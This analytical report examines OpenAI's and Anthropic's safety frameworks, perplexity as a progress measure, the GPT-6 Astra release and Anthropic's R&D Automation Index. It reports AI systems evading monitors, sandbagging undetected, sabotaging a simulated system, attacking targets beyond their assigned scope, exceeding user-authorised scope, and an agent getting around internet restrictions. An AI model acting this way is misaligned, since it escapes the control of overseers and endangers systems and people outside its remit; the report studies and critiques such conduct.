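OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Broadly, a model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at Critical could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

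OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that has reached High. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. Google DeepMind's framework similarly allows that company to take its competitors' models into account.

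For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The main consequence is stronger security, which makes sense because anyone who stole such a model could use it to speed up their own AI research.

Critical means that a model can fully automate AI research and development. Under the framework, a model meets this definition if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in one-fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

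After its agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. The April 2025 definitions may therefore change, or may already have changed.

### Whether the intern implies High

| | Research intern | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None stated | The same researchers in 2024 | The pace of progress in 2024 |
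| What counts | Completing well-defined research tasks | The effect on every researcher's work | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the speed |
| Human involvement | People direct the work | The model acts as an assistant | Research is fully automated |
| Duration | Includes tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days | None stated | The faster pace lasts several months |

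A company could truthfully announce the intern and also report that it had not reached the High threshold. An intern needs well-defined tasks, whereas a good mid-career engineer can take a vague problem, work out what needs doing and notice when the original plan was wrong. The intern also only has to be capable of certain tasks, while High requires an effect across the whole research staff. A capable system would not have that effect if it were too expensive to run widely or if checking its output took as long as doing the work.

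The usage figures weaken this defence somewhat. The median researcher already used agents every day, and several tireless but mediocre assistants might help a researcher as much as one good engineer would. The framework does not explain how to make that comparison. Someone could use OpenAI's own evidence to argue either that it had reached High, citing the growth in agent use, or that it had not, citing how often people had to intervene.

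The High threshold is also measured against researchers' own work in 2024, but OpenAI started tracking experiments per experimenter in January 2025, so that series cannot show how far productivity has risen since 2024. A timed trial would be better evidence. OpenAI could give one group of researchers its current agents and another only the tools of 2024, assign both the same projects, and have someone who does not know which group did the work judge the results. This would be expensive and would take researchers away from their normal work, but it would come much closer to testing the threshold than counting agents' hours.

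OpenAI mentioned the Preparedness Framework in its announcement only in connection with Astra's possible cyber capabilities. It did not say how the intern compared with the framework's High threshold for self-improvement. Readers would have learned more about the company's safety obligations from even one paragraph on why it thought its models were above or below that threshold than from most of the usage figures.

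The March 2028 goal is closer to Critical. People would still supervise the automated researcher, so OpenAI could announce one without claiming to have fully automated its research. But one of the two signs of Critical is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, and a supervised agent could do that. OpenAI is therefore working toward a system that could bring it close to the level at which its framework requires it to stop. The company acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and said it would slow or stop development if it could not adequately safeguard a system.

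### What perplexity measures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released a measure of progress that goes back before 2024. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the perplexity of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that developers kept out of the training data.

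Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for each token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

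Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69 and 1.39, and the log-perplexity would be their average, 1.04. A lower value means better predictions. Researchers also call this number the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. Perplexity is e raised to this number.

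The differences between models look small on this scale. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 corresponds to about 47%. Pachocki argued that these improvements matter because they bring new abilities. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he linked GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, to fluent conversation and GPT-4, at about 0.91, to productive step-by-step reasoning. After more than a year of giving its models open mathematical problems, OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, which began producing what Pachocki called groundbreaking results.

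He expected more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, although he did not know what they would be and thought OpenAI might not be testing for them. This is a serious problem for any safety framework built around specific capabilities, because a company cannot set a threshold for an ability it has not thought of. But the link between perplexity and particular abilities is weaker than a list of examples makes it seem. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a lower score and better mathematics could appear together because everything about the models was improving over time.

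### How fast perplexity has fallen

OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months.

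The ratio depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed for years in most of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure. The models had still become much more useful, mainly because OpenAI had improved the training that follows pretraining and taught them to reason at length before answering.

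A LessWrong user argued in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI may simply have been catching up. In gw's account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It also had a lot of room to train larger models. The timing fits with a statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. gw did not claim to have proved this explanation but thought any alternative should have to be shown to be better.

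OpenAI gave a similar explanation in a footnote that The Free Press Journal reported, attributing the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. It added that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. So the data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but weak evidence that its AI systems were the reason.

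METR's sevenfold ratio and the fivefold speed-up in the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical measure different things, so the larger number doesn't show that OpenAI has reached Critical. Critical concerns the time between generations of finished models, and a model must have caused the speed-up. METR's ratio concerns the score of base models, whatever the cause, and compares 2026 with a longer and unusually slow period. OpenAI could have a sevenfold acceleration in perplexity while still far from Critical, or could approach Critical through better training after pretraining while perplexity barely changed.

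### What outsiders can check

The published series lets outsiders test some of OpenAI's claims about its own progress. For example, they can see that pretraining had not stopped improving, and they can fit their own trend lines. They cannot reproduce the scores, because the test text comes from OpenAI's private code and the company has not released the base models. Raschka also wanted to see the scores plotted against the computing used in training. That would help distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to more computing, which a chart of scores over time cannot do.

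There are also technical reasons for caution. OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thought this possible but unlikely. The company also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token becomes harder to predict, and a better model can get a worse score. That could have hidden some progress in the slow period and made the later acceleration look larger.

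The choice of training data can also affect the score. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared small models trained with methods and data from different years. It used ten benchmarks rather than loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's series could have a similar problem, since a model that has seen more code of the kind OpenAI writes should predict OpenAI's code better, even if it is no more capable at anything else.

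Microsoft has shown that companies can compare their models. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies with different tokenizers could instead report bits per byte, which measures prediction per byte of text and so does not depend on the tokenizer. But Microsoft scored its own model, and its test did not verify OpenAI's results. The four outside assessors that OpenAI appointed that month will initially focus on alignment and safeguards, as described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

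### Perplexity as a shared limit

Pachocki also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. One possible condition for crossing a limit was having a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thought AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027 and doubted that safety research would keep up.

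If companies adopted the proposal, it would turn a progress measure into almost a capability threshold. It currently commits OpenAI to nothing. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki had not set the first limit either.

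He listed several weaknesses of the measure himself, and Mint's *Explained* summarised them. Companies use different test sets and training data, and perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, the score will improve more slowly even if each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. A company that looked only at how fast the score was improving could wrongly conclude that progress was slowing. Perplexity also leaves out whatever a model gains after pretraining.

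That last weakness is central to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the reply from Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

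| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but very different capabilities. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies could find ways to game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers intended, so the limit could make some safety problems worse.

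These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan preferred a combination of measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He also suggested a waiting period before companies use a new frontier model internally to develop its successor. The waiting period would apply directly to the kind of work OpenAI's research intern does, whereas a perplexity limit would affect that work only if the underlying base model crossed the limit.

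## Three release decisions: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld or restricted three models because of their own test results. Only the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra clearly followed from a capability threshold in a published safety framework. Anthropic described its decision on Claude Mythos Preview as separate from its framework, and OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a kind of failure for which its framework has no threshold.

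### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. Instead, it used the model in a defensive cybersecurity programme with selected partners. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. Mythos Preview had scored far higher on many benchmarks than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous frontier model.

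Anthropic said in the same card that its Responsible Scaling Policy was not the reason it kept the model from the public. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes its statement that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party summary of the card, calls the decision a separate judgement about cyber risks.

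The commenter was arguing against the view that the policy had therefore failed. Anthropic may have seen specific threats that justified a limited release but that the policy was not meant to catch. Both views could be right, because a policy can work as written and still not cover the risk that matters most for a particular model. But a voluntary decision doesn't bind Anthropic next time, so it could release a similar model without breaking a published commitment.

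Under the policy, if Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company failed to meet this requirement. The complaint is about reporting and gives no reason to think that the policy required Anthropic to withhold the model.

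Withholding the model from the public also did little to reduce the risks of using it inside the company, where staff had already used it widely. Anthropic published a separate assessment of these risks, including the possibility that a model with powerful access could tamper with the results of safety research. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version, but technical employees could read the full text, and the company said it would show that text to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

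An outsider can't verify from any of these documents why Anthropic made a voluntary decision, but its next release is better evidence. In June, Anthropic released the most capable model it had trained, in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a few trusted partners. This fits Anthropic's stated concern about cyber misuse, since the company offered the public a more capable model once it had safeguards it considered strong enough.

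### What Critical means in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers cyber capabilities directly and sets the following two levels. A zero-day exploit is a method of attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
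| Before external release | Safeguards against misuse that meet a High standard | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Inside the company | High-standard security, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

The requirement to halt is limited because it ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself considers suitable. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had no models at this level and expected to update the document before it had any.

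The obligations also start before a formal finding, because models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical need extra safeguards during development. The company therefore had to act on strong warning signs, even if it was still testing the model.

A forum post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible but criticised its safeguards sections for generally not specifying a level of assurance. Without a specified level, two people could agree about how often a safeguard fails and still disagree about whether it sufficiently minimises the risk. This became a practical problem when OpenAI had to decide whether it could release Astra.

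### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI slowed its work in July and August because of the July incident at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and because of evidence about Astra itself. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

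| What OpenAI paused | How long | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From immediately after the July incident, with workloads resuming individually | A review of the safeguards, if there was reasonable evidence they were not working |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | The same review |
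| Internal work on Astra that lacked the new security controls | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | Extra safeguards during development |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Extra safeguards if the resulting model was likely to reach Critical |

The first two pauses went beyond what the framework explicitly required. The third is the clearest example of a threshold changing what OpenAI did, because it began as soon as the company thought Astra might have reached Critical. The fourth is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to both the incident and the early evidence about Astra, without saying how much each contributed.

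Under the new controls, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. These are all the company's own descriptions, but the expense suggests that it wanted more than the appearance of caution.

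### The evidence that Astra had reached Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. The possibility that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training makes this score weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that.

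OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and used two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test.

The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra an objective, source code and standard research tools, and allowed it up to 64 subagents. They supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's protections. The experts later found that this build lacked some security features of the official version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

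The security company Irregular tested Astra independently, with more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical refers to hardened targets, so OpenAI could have cited these results to argue that Astra was only at High. Tests by OpenAI's own experts covered a browser and an operating system, which may not count as the "many" systems in the definition's first condition. The framework allows OpenAI to weigh all the evidence together, and the company took the more cautious view.

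Outsiders could not repeat the experts' tests because OpenAI withheld the products' names while the flaws might remain unpatched. OpenAI did report the flaws to the software's maintainers, who could confirm that the flaws were real but not that Astra had found them without human help.

The card also helps with a question that OpenAI left open three days later, when it announced its research intern. Astra correctly debugged 78% of a set of real problems from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced staff hours or days to solve. That is below the score OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement. This is only one test, and it does not measure Astra's effect on researchers' work.

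### Whether the release met the framework

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's restrictions on the model mainly concerned cybersecurity. The company initially let a small group of testers use it for advanced cyber work, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In one of OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

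Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI accepted this drawback for customers in order to release the model.

OpenAI appears to have followed the framework's release procedure. It prepared an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary that left out details useful to attackers. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards and found no jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that helped with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them.

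It is less clear whether OpenAI met the requirement to halt development. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation, OpenAI also restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. The framework allowed this only if OpenAI had by then specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

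OpenAI's August and September posts describe many controls, including isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model and tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. The posts do not set out a Critical standard to compare these controls with. On 18 August, OpenAI still described bringing the new safeguards into the Preparedness Framework as future work. OpenAI (2026) had confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach, and Astra's system card used the definitions from April 2025.

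On the most favourable reading, the controls OpenAI introduced in August were the missing standard. In that case, the company complied with the wording of the framework but wrote the standard after seeing the model that had to meet it. If OpenAI had published an update beforehand, as it had expected to, outsiders would have had something to hold the company to.

### Astra's ability to evade monitoring

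OpenAI relied partly on monitoring to stop Astra from taking harmful actions on its own, yet Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its written reasoning was often shorter and less informative. Astra was also much better at controlling that reasoning when asked, following OpenAI's arbitrary rules about how to write it in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a simulated version of the company's systems and hide the evidence. Astra sometimes succeeded without triggering the most urgent alert. A more sensitive monitor that had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught almost all the attempts. When instructed to, Astra could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

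The framework lists the ability to undermine safeguards as a "research category", so OpenAI studies it but sets no High or Critical threshold for it. If a model with this ability is at High or Critical in another category, the framework suggests requiring a case that the safeguards hold up despite the ability. OpenAI argued that Astra evaded monitors mostly when told to, and that in other tests it respected restrictions more often than Sol. OpenAI also promised not to accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model was aligned, but it did not give the limit in the card.

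OpenAI's best evidence that Astra respects restrictions was a test with decoy targets. Researchers gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, which a well-behaved model would leave alone. Sol attacked the decoys in about 55% of cases and Astra in none. On 9 September OpenAI revised the card to stress that this did not prove Astra would be reliable elsewhere. Astra also showed more frequent signs than Sol of knowing it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

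The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a less favourable result. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web on 28 September, reported that a pre-release version of Astra had attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for these supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that the target depends on. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so the figures don't show how often the released product would do this. They also count completed attacks, so some of the increase may be due to Astra's greater skill. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat OpenAI's decoy test as conclusive, and it shows why outsiders need to design and run their own tests.

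### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving the release after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope users had authorised. Outsiders could compare this account with OpenAI's published policies, but they had no system card or test results for the model.

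The framework's three tracked categories do not include staying within scope, so failing such a test does not move a model to High or Critical. The two closest entries, the research categories of long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, have no thresholds either.

The framework's rules on safeguards could still have been relevant. If GPT-6.1 Astra had the same cyber capabilities as its predecessor, OpenAI would have needed to show that the model was unlikely to cause severe harm by acting on its own. One argument the framework lists is that the model reliably follows instructions, so the case for releasing a model that kept exceeding its authority would be weaker. But OpenAI could also rely on monitoring or restricted access, and the framework sets no maximum rate of unauthorised actions.

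In August OpenAI had announced that it now required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and it had introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra most likely failed a standard of this kind, which OpenAI had adopted but not published in full. If so, OpenAI deserves credit for reportedly giving up a planned release that no published threshold clearly prohibited. But because the standard is not fully public, OpenAI could also lower it without the public knowing.

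The report followed another pause. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents during the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Neither account shows that the pause and the shelved release had the same cause.

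After shelving a release, a company could train the model further, use it internally under restrictions or abandon it. It is unclear from the September reports which of these OpenAI chose. The company continued to build products on the original Astra. On 29 September, it added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", a set of always-on agents powered by that model.

### Safety cases before training

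In September OpenAI also proposed that safety cases come before frontier training runs. Under the 2025 framework, the company assesses a model before deployment and may do so earlier in development if it expects severe risks. With a safety case before training, the company would make its first decision while it could still avoid creating a dangerous model.

OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until staff were already using the model, and it then had to pause work that did not meet the new security requirements. With a safety case, the company would have had to settle those requirements before training began.

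Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the case would have to rest on forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and on evidence that the company could contain it if the forecasts were too low. Measures such as perplexity might help forecast general progress, but they would not show whether the model will be able to break into a hardened browser. The company would therefore need to assume a wide range of possible capabilities and prepare for the more dangerous ones.

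The proposal's value would also depend on who judges the safety case. If OpenAI wrote the case and approved it privately, outsiders would know only that the company had decided to proceed. An outside reviewer with access to the security plans and earlier test results could at least check whether the company had set its stopping conditions before the run began.

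## Anthropic's index of how much AI research Claude leads

On 17 September 2026, eleven days after OpenAI announced its research intern, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude leads. The estimate was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic considers the index a prototype. It comes closer than OpenAI's usage figures to measuring what AI does in research, but it does not show how much AI speeds up the research, and Claude does the grading. No value of the index triggers action under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

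### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic wanted this kind of evidence because it believed public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June, argues that this takes direct evidence from inside AI companies. One public benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later, but a model that can reproduce a paper may still be little use for the messier tasks that fill most of a researcher's week.

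The index appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents.
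2. It grouped them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow, with 378 at the narrowest level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks and how much of the work AI did.
4. A separate Claude model judged the level of automation.

The levels come from a scale by Epoch AI, whose researchers listed more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automated it. They called the list a "best first attempt", based on a literature review and brainstorming, and asked readers to point out mistakes. It appeared in a newsletter whose posts, according to Epoch AI, give only their authors' views. Anthropic applied the scale from this fairly informal proposal to a much longer list of tasks from its own records.

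| Level | AI's role | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | People do all the work |
| AL1 and AL2 | Assists | AI helps, but does less than at AL3 |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 | Leads | AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | Fully autonomous | AI does the work with no person involved |

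The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most for the headline figure. Suppose a training run has slowed and a researcher asks Claude to fix it. If she tells it which logs to read, looks at what it finds and chooses each next step, the work is at AL3. If she asks only for a fix and gets back a diagnosis and a tested change to the code, it is at AL4. Many real tasks would fall in between, for example when the researcher has to step in twice.

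### The results for August

Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, all of it above AL3. Roughly 64% was at AL3, and less than 10% was below it. None was at AL5. According to Mint, a system at that level would identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

Anthropic presents the index partly as a way to see how close the industry is to fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. The 26% figure is an uncertain guide to this, because Claude could come to lead almost all of Anthropic's research while people still chose its goals and caught its worst mistakes. Automating those people's work might be harder than all the automation that came before.

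The jump from under 1% may also overstate the change in Claude's abilities. A scale with a few broad levels can shift suddenly when many tasks are just below a boundary. If Claude needed four human corrections on most of its tasks in February and only one in August, a moderate improvement could have moved much of its work from "collaborates" to "leads". Still, researchers would notice having to correct an agent once instead of four times, so the rise probably reflects a real change in how they work.

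### Agents, monitoring and safety computing

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks all their actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

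A second system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which this process sends roughly one in every one to two million to a human reviewer. Human oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the automated systems correctly identify the most serious cases.

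These figures show that Anthropic monitors a great deal of activity, but they do not measure how well the monitors work. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor often misses it. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of this monitoring system found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could provide better evidence by planting harmful actions among the ordinary ones and publishing the share that the monitors catch, much as OpenAI did when it told Astra to sabotage a simulated system. The claim of complete coverage also concerns Anthropic's most-used platform, so it does not show how closely the company watches agents elsewhere.

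Anthropic's third set of figures covers the share of computing power that went to safety work. In the week of 13 to 20 July, this was about 6% of the computing power used for all its AI research and development, and about 12% of that used for the part AI itself drove. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this as 6% to 12% going to "safety monitoring", but monitoring is only one kind of safety work, and the two percentages are shares of different totals.

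Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the company also cautioned that computing is an imperfect measure of a company's focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot of people's time while needing less computing than training a frontier model. For example, a team that spends a month reading transcripts might use less computing than a single training experiment. Safety's share of computing can also fall while safety work grows. If Anthropic doubled its research computing and the safety share dropped from 6% to 4%, safety researchers would still have a third more computing than before. One week is also a short sample, since a large training run could start or finish in the middle of it.

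### Why a share of work is not a speed-up

The same share of AI-led work is compatible with very different research speeds, so the index does not measure how much faster Anthropic's research has become.

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and Claude now leads the work that took up 26 of them. If Claude does that work five times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the 26 days shrink to 5.2 and the other 74 stay the same. The project now takes 79.2 days, so it goes about 1.26 times as fast. Even if Claude finished its part instantly, the project would still take 74 days, a speed-up of only 1.35. This is an example of Amdahl's law:

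speed-up = 1 / Σ(wᵢ / sᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the share of the original time that one kind of work took, and sᵢ is how many times faster that work now goes.

AI may also speed up the work on which it only collaborates. If the 64% of work at AL3 goes 1.5 times as fast, it takes about 42.7 days instead of 64. Adding Claude's 5.2 days and the 10 days of unchanged work gives about 57.9 days, or a speed-up of 1.73. The table shows how much the overall speed-up depends on the speed of the AL3 work. All the speeds in it are invented, and every row fits the August index if "more than 90%" means exactly 90%.

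| Speed of AL4 work (26%) | Speed of AL3 work (64%) | Speed of other work (10%) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.9 times, because checking AI's work costs more time than it saves | Unchanged | 1.16 |
| 5 times | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.26 |
| 5 times | 1.5 times | Unchanged | 1.73 |
| 5 times | 3 times | Unchanged | 2.74 |

The calculation assumes that the percentages are shares of the time the work took before AI. If 26% were instead the share of time that AI-led work takes now, the speed-up would be 2.04. In a project that now takes 100 days, the 26 days of work led by Claude, at five times the old speed, would once have taken 130 days. Adding the other 74 days gives 204 days for the whole project. If the index counts tasks without regard to how long they take, neither calculation is right. Converting the index into a speed-up therefore requires knowing how Anthropic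 weights the tasks.

It also assumes that tasks happen one after another, that the amount and quality of the work stay the same, and that each speed includes the time people spend checking. None of these assumptions holds in real research. A training run that needs six weeks of computing will take six weeks however quickly an agent writes the code. But researchers with faster tools may try ideas they would previously have dropped, and one of those ideas could matter more than all the time saved.

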